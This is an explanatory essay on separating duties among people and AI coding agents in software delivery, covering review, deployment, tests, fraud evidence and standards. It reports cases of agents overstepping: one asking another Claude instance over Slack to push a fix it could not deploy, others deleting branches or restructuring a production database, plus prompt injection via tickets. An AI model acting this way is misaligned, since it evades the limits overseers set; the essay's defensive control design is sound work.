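# Separation of duties for AI agents in software delivery

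## How a code change reaches users, and who does what

Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may carry out all the steps needed to cause harm and hide it. The rule comes from accounting, where the clerk who approves a payment should not also record it. Software companies apply it to code changes, so whoever writes a change should not also approve it and release it to users. The simplest form is the four-eyes principle, which requires a second person to approve an action before it takes effect.

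A growing share of code changes comes from coding agents, AI systems that edit code, run commands and propose changes with little step-by-step direction. Companies that use them have to decide which steps an agent may take and which it may not combine.

### One change to billing code

Suppose a company sells a $30 monthly subscription. A customer who cancels halfway through still pays for the full month, and the head of customer service wants the company to refund the unused days. The change begins as a request, usually a ticket in a tracking system that states what the company wants and why.

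A developer takes the ticket and writes the code on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the shared version unchanged. The new code multiplies the monthly price by the number of unused days and divides by the number of days in the month. The developer also writes tests, small programs that run the code on known cases and check the results. In one test, a customer cancels after ten days of April, with 20 of 30 days unused, and the expected refund is $20.

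When the work looks finished, the developer opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the hosting platform, such as GitHub or GitLab, holds for checks and approval before they become part of the main code. Opening it triggers continuous integration (CI), the automated builds and tests that run on every proposed change. CI runs the old tests along with the new ones, so if the refund code breaks invoicing, a test should fail at this stage.

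A colleague then reviews the pull request by reading the differences between the old and new code, asking questions, and either approving the change or sending it back. Most teams enforce this with required approval, a repository setting that blocks the next step until a set number of eligible reviewers have approved.

The next step is the merge, which adds the change to the main code but doesn't yet affect customers. A build then turns the main code into the packaged program that the company's servers run, and a deployment puts that package into production, the live system that users depend on. In some companies a release manager starts the deployment, while in others the merge triggers both the build and the deployment, and nobody makes a further decision. Afterwards someone watches for faults and can roll back to the previous version if the refunds are wrong.

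### The roles

*The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to the software development lifecycle from the AI developer Anthropic, describes a traditional arrangement in which product managers write requirements, engineers build, quality teams verify and release teams ship. Separation of duties depends less on these job titles, which vary between companies, than on what each role has the power to do.

| Role | In the billing change | What the role controls |
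|---|---|---|
| Requester | Asks for refunds of unused days | What the change is for |
| Developer | Writes the refund code | What the code does |
| Owner of the tests | Chooses the cases and the expected refunds | Which faults CI can detect |
| Reviewer | Reads and approves the pull request | Whether the change joins the main code |
| Deployer | Starts or authorises the release | Whether and when customers get it |
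| Administrator of the rules | Sets required approval and decides who may approve or deploy | Whether the other limits hold at all |

The administrator is easy to overlook because they never touch the refund code. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of a community specification for protecting software against tampering, describes an administrator who removes the protection on a repository, pushes a change, and restores the protection to hide what they did. Ownership of the tests also tends to be overlooked, because the developer ordinarily takes it on along with the code.

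### The same change with a coding agent

The agent should have only the developer's role. An engineer gives it the ticket, the agent writes the refund code and opens a pull request, a second engineer reviews the change, and the release manager deploys it. The agent cannot release anything to customers by itself. No one else can either, provided the reviewer is not the engineer who instructed the agent.

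If that engineer instructs the agent and then approves its pull request, one person has decided both what the code does and whether it may join the main code. The platform still records two accounts, the agent's as author and the engineer's as reviewer. An account is only the login under which the platform records an action, while the decision-maker is the person or system whose judgement settled it. SLSA describes using a bot account together with a personal one as a common way around review, and suggests either barring bots from contributing and reviewing or requiring more human reviews where they do. The engineer can therefore get the change into the main code alone, even though the agent holds only one role.

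When an agent that writes code takes on a second role, much depends on which role it is. Very often, the agent also writes the tests. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 23% of 48,563 commits (recorded sets of edits) by coding agents in 1,219 repositories added or changed test files, compared with 13% of other commits. An agent may also change how the tests run. GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) lists changes to CI configuration among the things an agent can do, sometimes without a person reviewing each step. An agent that writes both the code and the tests still needs someone's approval, but the reviewer now sees passing tests that rest on the same assumptions as the code.

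The combination of developer and reviewer roles matters most, because an agent with both can write the refund code, approve it and merge it. If the merge triggers deployment, the code reaches customers without anyone else having looked at it. Where a release manager authorises each deployment, the agent can merge the code but cannot release it alone. This is a real safeguard, but a weaker one than it appears, because a release manager normally checks that a change has been approved and does not read the code again. A company can also give the review to a second agent. How far the two agents count as separate parties then depends on how far they make the same mistakes and share the same controller.

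If one agent held every role, it could detect a rise in complaints about refunds, write the ticket, change the code, write the tests, and approve, merge and deploy the change. With administrator rights, it could also lift any rule that blocked it. The records would look complete, with a ticket, passing tests, an approval and a release entry, but none of them would show that a second party had agreed to anything. Anthropic already recommends the early part of this loop in a guide, which describes monitoring that starts Claude with no person involved when a metric leaves its normal range. Claude then diagnoses the fault and writes the request for a fix. The same guide keeps a human approval before the merge and a named release manager before production.

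### How much of the work agents now do

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing. The filing does not define a contribution or state how much of the code goes into production without human edits, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* lists lower figures for other companies: 75% for Google, more than 65% for Snap and around 50% for Robinhood. It warns that some of these numbers refer to new code and others to shipped or AI-assisted code.

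Broader samples have their own weaknesses. DX, which measures the productivity of software teams, reports in *AI in engineering* that AI-authored code made up more than half of merged code in the second quarter of 2026. The figure averages developers' own estimates at over 400 companies, and DX interprets it in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* as the share of work that developers hand to AI, rather than a count of code. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) sampled 1,990 recent pull requests in public GitHub repositories in late November and found visible signs of an agent in 17.8% of them. This is a minimum, because many tools commit under the developer's own name.

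Agents' role in writing code and tests is settled. *Assistance to Autonomy* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviewed 92 studies of agents in software development and found agents most mature where running something gives an objective result, as in testing, deployment and maintenance. Only 13 of the studies took place in industry, so the review is a better guide to research than to company practice.

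Companies differ most in how they handle review and merging. OpenAI's *Building an AI-Native Engineering Team* assigns the first review to agents and leaves the final review and the merge to engineers. Vercel, a web-hosting company, has an agent that approves and merges the changes it classes as low-risk, as the company describes in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*.

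Anthropic's own practice is harder to classify. Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that an internal Claude agent merges more than half of all code and that engineers own final approval. But Clinton also describes automated approvals, of which people check only a sample, and human review reserved for regulated or critical code, so "final approval" evidently does not mean that a person reads every change.

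Amplifying examined 268 merged public pull requests by agents from July and August 2026, all in repositories with an organisation behind them or at least ten stars. It found that 44% had a human reviewer other than the author. In the other 56%, the person running the agent may have read the change before merging it, but no second person reviewed it.

### Error and misuse

Separation of duties is meant to prevent two harms, and the billing change can suffer either of them.

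The first is honest error. Suppose the developer, human or agent, writes code that divides by 30 in every month. A customer who cancels after one day of a 28-day February has 27 unused days and receives $27.00 instead of $28.93. The April test still passes because April has 30 days.

The second is misuse. Suppose the developer adds a line that sends refunds for expired cards to a bank account the developer controls. The line may look like an ordinary fallback for failed payments. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* cites a similar real case at the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap, where a contractor with access to the repository pushed a change that redirected funds to the contractor. SLSA says two-person review "could have caught" the change, which is plausible but isn't evidence that it would have.

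An intruder who steals a developer's login can do whatever a dishonest insider can. With a coding agent, the intruder may not need the login, because agents read tickets, web pages and other people's code, where an attacker can plant instructions for the agent to follow. This is called prompt injection. Clinton lists a compromised or prompt-injected agent that introduces a malicious change among the threats Anthropic designs against.

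An agent can also step outside its task without an attacker being involved. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes an agent that deleted branches after misreading an instruction and another that attempted to restructure a production database. The company attributes these incidents to overeagerness. They resemble error in motive, but they belong with misuse for the design of controls, because the agent took a step that nobody had authorised and better code tests would not have stopped it.

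Clinton describes an incident-response agent that could read production logs and write documents but could not deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it used Slack to ask another Claude instance, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. Clinton concludes that the limits on an agent have to cover its access to other agents, and that they should restrict what the agent can access and do instead of relying on the model's instructions.

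A control can work against one harm and fail against the other because an honest author wants the check to succeed, while a dishonest one looks for a way around it. How well a second party catches errors depends on whether they know something the first did not. Even an independent reviewer will miss the February fault if they also think of a month as 30 days, but they might well notice the unfamiliar bank account. By contrast, a single test for February exposes the error at once and keeps doing so for years, but an insider who also owns the tests will not write one for expired cards.

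Other controls also protect against some problems but not others. A release manager who deploys only approved changes blocks code that someone tried to slip past review, but lets the February fault through because it was approved. Rolling back a change repairs a fault once customers complain, but it does not recover money that has left the company, and a careful thief tries to avoid the complaints that would prompt a rollback.

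Exceptions to review show most clearly how guarding against mistakes differs from guarding against attacks. Exempting documentation adds little risk of accidental damage, because a badly worded help page rarely breaks billing. SLSA describes how an attacker could use the same exemption by submitting a malicious program under the file name help.md, which meets every written rule, and waiting for a person or an automated process to run it.

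## Where the rule comes from, and whether it works among people

Accountants keep four duties apart when money leaves a company. One person authorises the payment, a second records it in the ledger, a third controls the bank account, and a fourth reconciles the ledger by comparing it with an outside record such as the bank statement. A thief normally needs at least two of these duties, one to take the money and one to hide the loss.

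### A payment fraud and how the rule blocks it

Suppose one clerk at the subscription company holds all four duties. The clerk adds a supplier called Northgate Maintenance, which is just a bank account the clerk controls, and writes an invoice from it for $4,800. The clerk approves the invoice, enters it as a maintenance expense and sends the money. At the end of the month the clerk compares the ledger with the bank statement, and they agree, because both show $4,800 to Northgate. Repeated every month, the fraud brings in $57,600 a year.

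| Duty | How the clerk uses it | If someone else holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising | Approves the false invoice | A manager asks who ordered the maintenance |
| Recording | Enters the theft as an expense | A bookkeeper asks for an approved invoice before making the entry |
| Holding assets | Sends the money | A treasurer pays only approved invoices |
| Reconciling | Reports that the records agree | A colleague asks for the contract behind an unfamiliar payee |

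Removing one duty does not always prevent fraud. A clerk who can only send money and reconcile could pay Northgate without any invoice, and then report that the ledger matches the bank statement. The rule also fails if the manager approves invoices without reading them, or takes a share of the stolen money.

An office with two employees cannot give four roles to four different people. Auditors may then accept a compensating control, a substitute check for when one person holds duties that should be separate. For example, the owner might get statements directly from the bank and read through the payees every month. She would probably notice Northgate, but only after the first $4,800 had been paid.

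### How the rule reached software

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight design principles for protecting data on computers. One of them, separation of privilege, is that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one. Once different parties hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Their examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the firing of a nuclear weapon. The key holders can be programs or organisations as well as individuals (passage reproduced for a computer security course in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*).

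Much of the security research of that period served the military, which mainly wanted to keep secrets. David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, argued in 1987 that businesses worry more about fraud and error in their records. In their model, users can change important data only through approved programs, and anyone who writes or certifies such a program may not run it on live data, so it takes two people to change what the programs do. Their paper prompted a workshop that October on how to define the integrity of information, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

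The rule gained legal force for many software teams through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 404, the management of a US-listed company must assess every year whether its controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion.

Code falls under the act because programs calculate many of the reported figures. Suppose the new refund code pays customers correctly but fails to subtract the refunds from revenue. With 2,000 cancellations a month and an average refund of $15, the company overstates its revenue by $360,000 a year, though nobody in the finance department has made a mistake. An auditor who tests the calculation in March can rely on it in December only if nobody could have changed the program unnoticed since March. Auditors therefore test IT general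 controls, which govern who can access, change and run the systems that produce the accounts.

Sathyanarayanan (2023), in *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit*, describes how auditors do this for code changes. They usually take change tickets as the main evidence of approval, but a change that skipped the ticketing system has no ticket. Sathyanarayanan therefore advises them to find a complete list of the changes that reached production. They should also examine each repository's review settings and who can alter them. A list of users on the day of the audit is not enough, because it would omit anyone who had access earlier and then lost it.

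Sathyanarayanan's minimum is that more than one person should be aware of any change that reaches production, which is weaker than requiring a second person to approve it. Sathyanarayanan does not always treat privileged access to both the code and production as a warning sign, since some teams build and operate the same system. Such teams can use several of the article's practices as compensating controls, including alerting all administrators when someone changes a review rule and searching the repository log monthly or quarterly for unauthorised merges.

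An auditor can find an approval on every sampled change without learning whether a reviewer ever stopped a bad one, so evidence that a second person reduces harm has to come from other sources.

### Evidence from fraud cases

For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveyed its members about frauds that people commit against their own employers. The report covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median case cost $104,000 and ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. The examiners named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in 33% of cases, an override of existing controls in 19% and a lack of management review in 18%.

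ACFE compares fraud cases with and without 18 controls, but separation of duties is not one of them. The nearest equivalents are management review and a policy of job rotation or mandatory holidays, which has someone else do the job for a while. Frauds lasted a median of 10 months in organisations with management review and 18 months in those without it. For job rotation or mandatory holidays, the figures were 8 and 12 months. In *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, the accounting firm Porte Brown lists the corresponding reductions in median loss as 55% and 49%.

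These differences are large, but the same list shows a 50% reduction for a formal code of conduct, which cannot stop a payment. A likelier explanation for much of the pattern is that well-run organisations have many controls and also notice fraud sooner. Organisation size alone probably explains little. Management review was in place at 41% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees, against 79% of larger ones, but median losses ranged only from $100,000 to $126,000 across ACFE's four size groups.

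Two or more people colluded in 49% of the frauds. The median loss was $55,000 for a lone perpetrator, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. ACFE suggests that accomplices find it easier to get round controls, but larger thefts may also require more people. Not every accomplice defeats a separation of duties. Other employees were the most frequent partners, but many were suppliers or customers, who held none of the company's duties.

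The survey includes only frauds that happened and came to light, so the 49% does not mean that the rule fails half the time. If separation of duties stops most lone thieves, a larger share of the remaining cases will involve collusion, so the figure could be high even if the rule works well. ACFE's data cannot show whether it does, because nobody counts the thefts that employees considered and gave up.

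### Experiments with a second person

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who acts alone and who needs a partner. Their results support the four-eyes principle less than its popularity would suggest.

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011), 192 participants in Munich played a bribery game for ten rounds with the same partners. A briber could send an official up to 12 units of play money, and the experimenter tripled the amount. An official who accepted could keep the money and do nothing, or pay 4 units to do the briber a favour. The favour was worth 16 units to the briber and cost "the public" 24. Depending on the session, the loss fell on other participants or reduced a donation to Doctors without Borders.

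In some versions one official decided, and in others two did, each with a veto. The two chose separately, chose again if they disagreed, and then had a minute to exchange messages. If they still disagreed, the honest option applied. If two officials each favour the corrupt deal a quarter of the time and decide independently, both will favour it only about 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25), so a veto should help a great deal.

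Adding a second official made corruption more common. Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official and 42% of the time with two who split the bribe. When each of the two received the full amount, so that their individual incentives matched those of a lone official, the rate was 47%. Schikora attributes the increase to the discussion between the officials. Pairs were better at working out that a reliable exchange of bribes and favours was profitable over ten rounds, and arguments about profit displaced arguments about the harm to others. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015), which compared China and Germany, also found groups more corrupt than individuals, both in offering and in taking bribes.

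In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) placed the second person on the briber's side instead. Both bribers had to agree and could not communicate with each other, according to *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018). Adding the second briber made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. The experiment differed from Schikora's in both communication and which side shared the decision, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the lack of communication caused the reduction.

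The most useful experiment for judging reviewers paid pairs of people for reporting matching die rolls. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) asked one player to roll a die in private and report the number to a partner, who then rolled in private and reported a number too. If the reports matched, each player received that number in euros; otherwise neither was paid. Honest pairs would match in 16.7% of rounds. Pairs in the experiment reported a match in 81.5%, and in half of the pairs the second player reported a match in all 20 rounds. People who played both roles alone reported matches in 55% of rounds.

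When Weisel and Shalvi then paid the second player a fixed euro whatever happened, the average fell from 16.3 matches in 20 rounds to 8.3. Fixing the first player's pay instead had nearly the same effect. Separating the players' interests therefore greatly reduced lying. But 8.3 is still well above the 3.3 expected from honest reports, so some people lied only to benefit their partner.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to a workplace. In *Collaborative dishonesty* (2021), Leib, Köbis and colleagues pooled 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants. They found more joint dishonesty in laboratories than in field studies, and more when no third party was harmed. Players in Weisel and Shalvi's game also could not be caught lying, whereas a colleague who approves a payment to Northgate leaves a name on the record.

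The roles differ too. Schikora's two officials both profited from the bribe, as if the developer who diverts refunds had offered the reviewer half. A reviewer on a normal salary is closer to the player with the fixed euro. None of these experiments asked the second person to look for honest mistakes in the first person's work, so they don't show whether a reviewer would catch the February fault. They do undermine the belief that a second signature protects against misuse regardless of who signs, because a partner who shares the gain and can talk the matter over may make misuse worse.

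### Whether the rule's assumptions hold for agents

Part of the protection comes from withholding access. A clerk who cannot send money cannot steal it that way, whatever the clerk's motives, and denying an agent permission to merge its own code restricts it in the same way. This is the best argument for extending the rule to agents, and it does not depend on any theory of how they behave. The rest depends on the two parties having separate interests, collusion being risky, individuals being personally liable, and nobody being able to do much damage before others notice.

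An agent has no use for a stolen refund, but the person who controls it may have a motive to embezzle. If one engineer instructs both the agent that writes the refund code and the agent that reviews it, one person controls both duties. Even if the agents have different controllers, an attacker can deceive both by planting instructions in a ticket they both read. This violates Saltzer and Schroeder's condition that no single deception should be enough to defeat the protection.

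A company has more say over an agent's aims than over an employee's. It can tell the reviewing agent to look only for faults and give it no target for the number of changes merged. Weisel and Shalvi's results are a reason to try this, although their participants wanted money and an agent may respond differently. Different instructions also do nothing about blind spots the two agents share from running on the same or similar models.

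A person who proposes collusion takes a risk, because the other person may report it. Clark and Wilson recommended choosing the people for a task at random, so that a conspirator could not count on a willing partner. An agent doesn't risk losing a job by asking another for help. The incident-response agent that Clinton describes needed only a Slack message to ask for help getting around its limits.

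In some respects, though, collusion is easier to prevent among agents. A company can start every review with a fresh agent that has no memory of the author, close the channels between them and keep a copy of every message. It can't do this with human colleagues, who remember each other and can talk in private. The officials in Schikora's experiment had ten rounds and a chat window to help them learn to cooperate, but a company doesn't have to give its agents repeated interactions or a way to chat.

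Agents can also do harm together without agreeing to. Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, describe a technology company with separate agents for sales, bookkeeping, staff pay and purchasing. No agent had conflicting access, and every access review passed. Over nine months the agents booked revenue, bought outside services and raised commissions on the same deals, and in 87 cases the commission exceeded the profit margin. Acciarri and Sullivan work for PwC, a consultancy that advises companies on such controls. They do not name the company, so the case may be hypothetical. The mechanism is still plausible, because dividing a task also divides the knowledge of it. A team of people might have made the same mistake, but a person who handled several of the steps might have noticed it. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend checking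 duties across the whole chain of actions instead of one system at a time.

Liability applies least well to agents, because an employee who approves a fraudulent payment can lose their job or face prosecution, whereas nobody can dismiss or fine an agent's account. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal, the entity to which a system grants permissions, as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". An agent's account meets that definition only in the sense that a log can show what it did. Defenders of the rule can reply that someone other than the code's author could always be held liable. Section 404 makes management responsible for the controls whether a person or an agent wrote the code, and a company can name an engineer to be responsible for each agent.

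That reply works only if the named engineer feels responsible, and sharing a decision can weaken that feeling. *Honesty of Groups* (Muehlheusser, Promann and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment on lying with 1,677 participants in 477 groups. Larger groups lied more, and the researchers attributed this to shared guilt, according to IZA's summary, *larger all male groups most prone to lying*. An engineer who sees that two agents have already approved a change might likewise take the final approval less seriously. This extrapolates from groups of people, but it is a reason not to assume that every added approver makes a change safer.

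Speed matters most for compensating controls. A monthly review of the bank statement is a tolerable substitute for separate duties when a clerk steals $4,800 at a time. But if agents merge 40 changes every working day and a manager reviews the repository log once a quarter, about 2,500 changes will go through between reviews, and later code may already depend on a bad one. Acciarri and Sullivan advise companies to monitor agents continuously because an agent's behaviour can vary from one run to the next, so a test result from March may not hold in April.

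Required approval works better when agents are fast, because a change stays blocked until it is approved, however quickly the agent wrote it. Automated checks can also keep up, for example by comparing every deployment with the list of approved changes within seconds. A human approver cannot speed up to match. If the agents produce 40 changes a day and the approver has four hours for reviews, each change gets six minutes.

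## Which roles should be kept apart

An approver with six minutes for each change cannot also supervise every other step, so a company has to choose which roles to separate. The six roles in the billing change form fifteen pairs. Combining the roles in five of these pairs, such as requester and developer, does little harm if someone else reviews the change. The other ten pairs need more care, and five of those include the administrator of the rules.

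### Static and dynamic separation

Static separation means a party may never hold both roles. If the company applies it to developers and reviewers, an engineer who writes billing code cannot approve any billing change, including a colleague's. Dynamic separation lets a party hold both roles, but not on the same change. Ruth, an engineer, may write the refund code and approve her colleague Daniel's invoice change, but may not approve her own refund code.

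Li, Tripunitara and Bizri (2007), in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, explain what each form needs. A company can enforce static separation just by assigning permissions carefully. Dynamic separation needs a history of who carried out each step on each change, which the system must check before allowing the next step. Hosting platforms already keep much of that history in the pull request, so dynamic separation takes a software team little extra work. It also suits small teams. With static separation, a team of three might have two developers and one reviewer, whose holiday would stop all releases.

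Static separation can fail when a person's rights change over time. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob orders goods, loses the right to order, gains the right to authorise payments, and pays for his own order, without ever holding both rights at once. Similarly, a developer who becomes a reviewer while their own pull request is still open could approve it. A company can prevent this by closing unfinished work before it changes someone's role, or by keeping a history of that work, which adds dynamic separation. The problem will come up more often with agents, because a company can give an agent different permissions for every run.

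Some access systems let a user hold both roles but use only one per session. The American standard for role-based access control calls this dynamic separation of duty, but Li and colleagues show that it does not separate the duties, because a user can write a change as developer, log out, and log in again as reviewer. Each run of a coding agent is much like a session. A rule that no run may both write and approve a change limits the damage from one hijacked run, but the engineer who controls the agent can start a second run to approve what the first one wrote.

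Both forms also depend on how the company has grouped permissions into roles. If a "maintainer" role includes writing, approving and merging, a rule that nobody may be both developer and reviewer does not stop a maintainer from doing all three. Automated accounts can leave a similar gap. *Control 2.8*, part of an unofficial guide to governing AI agents at financial firms, warns that on Microsoft's platform these accounts do not belong to user groups, so limits attached to groups may not apply to them. It recommends auditing their permissions separately and reviewing them every quarter.

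### The pairs

A party that both develops and reviews a change can add the expired-card line to the refund code without anyone else reading it. Dynamic separation is enough here, provided it also covers whoever instructed an agent to write the change. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to documents that AI agents consult, so whoever publishes a version must not be its author, even if they hold the reviewer role. The system enforces this where it changes a document's status, so a user cannot get round it with modified software. But ContextNest typically identifies people by email address, so one person with two addresses could write a version under one and publish it under the other.

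A pull request can change during review. If Daniel reviews Ruth's change and adds a correction, he becomes an author of that part. SLSA's *Source*, the part of the specification that covers how code enters a repository, therefore also requires review of the final version.

Two engineers can review each other's work. A lone developer can pay an outsider to review the code that moves money. ContextNest has a single-author mode in which new documents don't need a second person's approval, but the version history still reveals tampering. A lone developer could likewise skip approval for low-risk code but keep a log that nobody can rewrite without being detected.

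A party that both develops and deploys can skip review. It can put a package with the expired-card line into production, collect the money for a week, and then restore the approved version, so the theft never appears in the main code. To prevent this, the company must deny developers direct access to production, which is a static separation. For an agent that develops code, this means giving it no production credentials. Developers may still start a deployment if the pipeline releases only approved code.

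The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which covers companies that handle card payments, gives an example for teams too small to divide these roles. A developer has an administrator account in development and a separate account with ordinary user rights in production. The developer still holds both roles, but the production account limits the damage they can do and leaves a record of their actions.

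Reviewer and deployer is the least dangerous of these combinations because neither role writes code. Someone who holds both can release a harmful change only if a developer supplies it. Separating the roles means a dishonest developer would have to win over two people instead of one, but it catches few errors, since a release manager seldom reads the code again. For routine changes, the same person can do both as long as they cannot edit the change. *Control 2.8* is stricter about agents that serve customers and requires the creator, reviewer, approver and deployer all to be different. For agents shared within a team, it requires only the creator and approver to differ.

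The requester is a less obvious risk. For example, the head of customer service might ask for refunds on expired cards to go to a "settlement account" that is really their own. An honest developer would build exactly what the ticket describes. If the head of customer service also approves the change, nobody else has a reason to ask whose account it is. The risk is greater with a coding agent because the requester in effect becomes the developer. The agent turns the ticket into code, and no human developer is there to question it.

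Dynamic separation is enough for this pair too, so someone other than the requester approves the change. The requester can still test whether the result does what they wanted. When a change affects where money goes, the approver should check its purpose with someone outside the requester's team. In a small company, the owner can do this by asking about the account directly instead of relying on the ticket. The same rule covers an agent that notices a fault and writes its own ticket.

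Developers who own the tests can leave out a case that would expose a fault in their code, either deliberately or because they didn't think of it. They should still help write the tests, because they know best where the code is likely to break. Someone else should supply the expected results for the important cases and approve any change to existing tests. For the refund code, the requester could put two worked examples in the ticket: $20 after ten days of April and $28.93 after one day of a 28-day February. This takes a few minutes, so even a small team can do it. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* goes further and lists development and testing among the functions that different individuals perform.

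An administrator of the rules can undo every other separation, so this role needs static separation from the rest. Dynamic separation would not work, because a check on who wrote and approved the refund change would not detect that the author had switched off required approval an hour earlier. The US standards agency NIST advises separating this role from the logs too. Staff who administer access should not also administer audits, according to the control text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*.

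No coding agent should be an administrator. SLSA defines an administrator as a human. AWS advises customers to label their agents and block anything with that label from taking on roles meant for human operators.

In a small team, the administrator will usually be a developer too. That person can use a separate account for changing the rules and have its privileges only when needed, which the PCI Security Standards Council suggests for privileged access in general. Temporary privileges still leave the gap that Bob used, so every rule change should also alert someone else, such as the owner or an outside accountant, and the administrator must not be able to turn the alert off.

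| Pair | What one party could do | Weakest adequate separation | In a small team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and reviewer | Put code that nobody else has read into the main code | Dynamic, covering both the author and whoever instructed the agent | Engineers review each other; a lone developer hires an outsider for code that moves money |
| Developer and deployer | Release unapproved code, then remove the evidence | Static for direct production access; developers may start a pipeline that releases only approved code | A separate production account with few rights |
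| Reviewer and deployer | Approve and release a colleague's bad change | None for routine changes if the reviewer cannot edit them; dynamic for code that moves money | The reviewer deploys and a third person gets notice of each release |
| Requester and approver | Ask for a change that benefits them and accept it | Dynamic | The owner checks the purpose of changes that affect money |
| Developer and owner of the tests | Hide a fault behind passing tests | Someone else supplies the key expected results and approves changes to existing tests | The requester puts worked examples in the ticket |
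| Administrator of the rules and any other role | Lift the rule that blocks them | Static, with no agent as administrator | A separate account, temporary powers, and alerts to someone else |

### Counting the parties

Checking duties one pair at a time can miss combinations that let too few people complete a task. Li and colleagues take an example from Clark and Wilson in which a company orders goods, records the invoice, checks the delivery and authorises payment. The company wants at least three people involved in every purchase, and the person who orders must not authorise payment. Suppose Alice can check deliveries and authorise payments, while Bob can order and record invoices. Ordering and authorising payment are separate, but Alice and Bob can complete a purchase without a third person.

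Li and colleagues therefore state the rule for the whole task:

1. List every permission that the task requires.
2. Choose *k*, the smallest number of parties who should have to cooperate.
3. Look at every group of *k* − 1 parties. If the members of any group hold all the permissions between them, the arrangement fails.

In the purchasing example, *k* is 3, so the check covers every group of two, and Alice and Bob fail it. In the four-eyes principle, *k* is 2, so the check is that no single party may hold all the permissions.

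The number of groups to check grows quickly as *k* increases. Li and colleagues proved that the general problem is coNP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. That matters little for software delivery, where *k* is usually two or three. With 200 accounts and a *k* of 3, a computer can check all 19,900 pairs almost instantly. Li and colleagues also proved that telling whether a set of rules against combining roles guarantees the condition is just as hard in general. A company with a small *k* can avoid that problem by checking the permissions directly.

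Changing the refund code takes three steps: writing the change, approving it and deploying it. Suppose the company requires at least two parties behind every change. If Ruth instructs the agent and approves its pull request, and the merge triggers deployment, the change involves two accounts, the agent's and Ruth's, but only one decision-maker. It therefore meets the requirement only if the company counts accounts rather than decision-makers.

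The answer changes with the arrangement. In this table, an agent counts towards the person or team that controls its instructions:

| Who takes part in the change | Accounts | Decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth instructs the agent and approves; the merge triggers deployment | 2 | 1 |
| Ruth instructs the agent and Daniel approves; the merge triggers deployment | 2 | 2 |
| Ruth instructs the agent and approves; a release manager deploys | 3 | 2 |
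| Ruth controls one agent that writes and another that approves; the merge triggers deployment | 2 | 1 |
| Ruth instructs the writing agent; an agent that only the security team controls approves; the merge triggers deployment | 2 | 2 |

All five arrangements look acceptable when judged by the number of accounts, and the one with a release manager looks the safest. Counting decision-makers instead rules out two of them and ranks the release manager's arrangement equal to Daniel's. Daniel's is better for catching errors because he reads the code.

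These figures cover only the people who took part in one change. If Daniel can also instruct the agent, he could do the whole job alone on another day, so the company would fail a static check. Most teams will want their engineers to do both, so they need dynamic separation, and the platform has to identify who instructed the agent on each change. An ordinary check on the author's account would show only the agent.

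Counting decision-makers is mainly useful for judging the risk of misuse. It underestimates how well Ruth's first arrangement catches honest errors, because the agent may have chosen to divide by 30, and Ruth reviews that line without having written it. It also overestimates how well the security team's agent catches them if both agents run on the same model, since they may both overlook that February has fewer than 30 days.

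### What the standards require

Most standards predate coding agents, and they differ in whether they name a role, a function or a human being. The broadest is control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). As reproduced in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5*, it requires an organisation to identify and document the "duties of individuals requiring separation" and set access rights to match. The organisation decides which duties those are, so AC-5 does not specifically require developers and reviewers to be separate.

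"Individuals" in AC-5 most naturally means people, but NIST's discussion of the control refers to "different individuals or roles", and an agent can hold a role. A company could therefore argue that an AI approval satisfies its own AC-5 policy. An assessor could reply that the control exists to prevent abuse by a person acting alone, and that two agents under one engineer do not prevent it. NIST also tells organisations to look across all their systems, because a conflict can span several of them. Acciarri and Sullivan describe this weakness in their case of the four agents. NIST did not change AC-5 in its minor release of August 2025.

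ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, also leaves open which roles to separate. OSA's *AC-05 Separation Of Duties* maps the NIST control to control 5.3 in ISO 27002:2022, the guidance that accompanies ISO 27001. That control calls for separating conflicting duties and areas of responsibility but gives no fixed list of pairs. An AI approval could pass if the company's risk assessment justifies it and the auditor accepts the reasoning.

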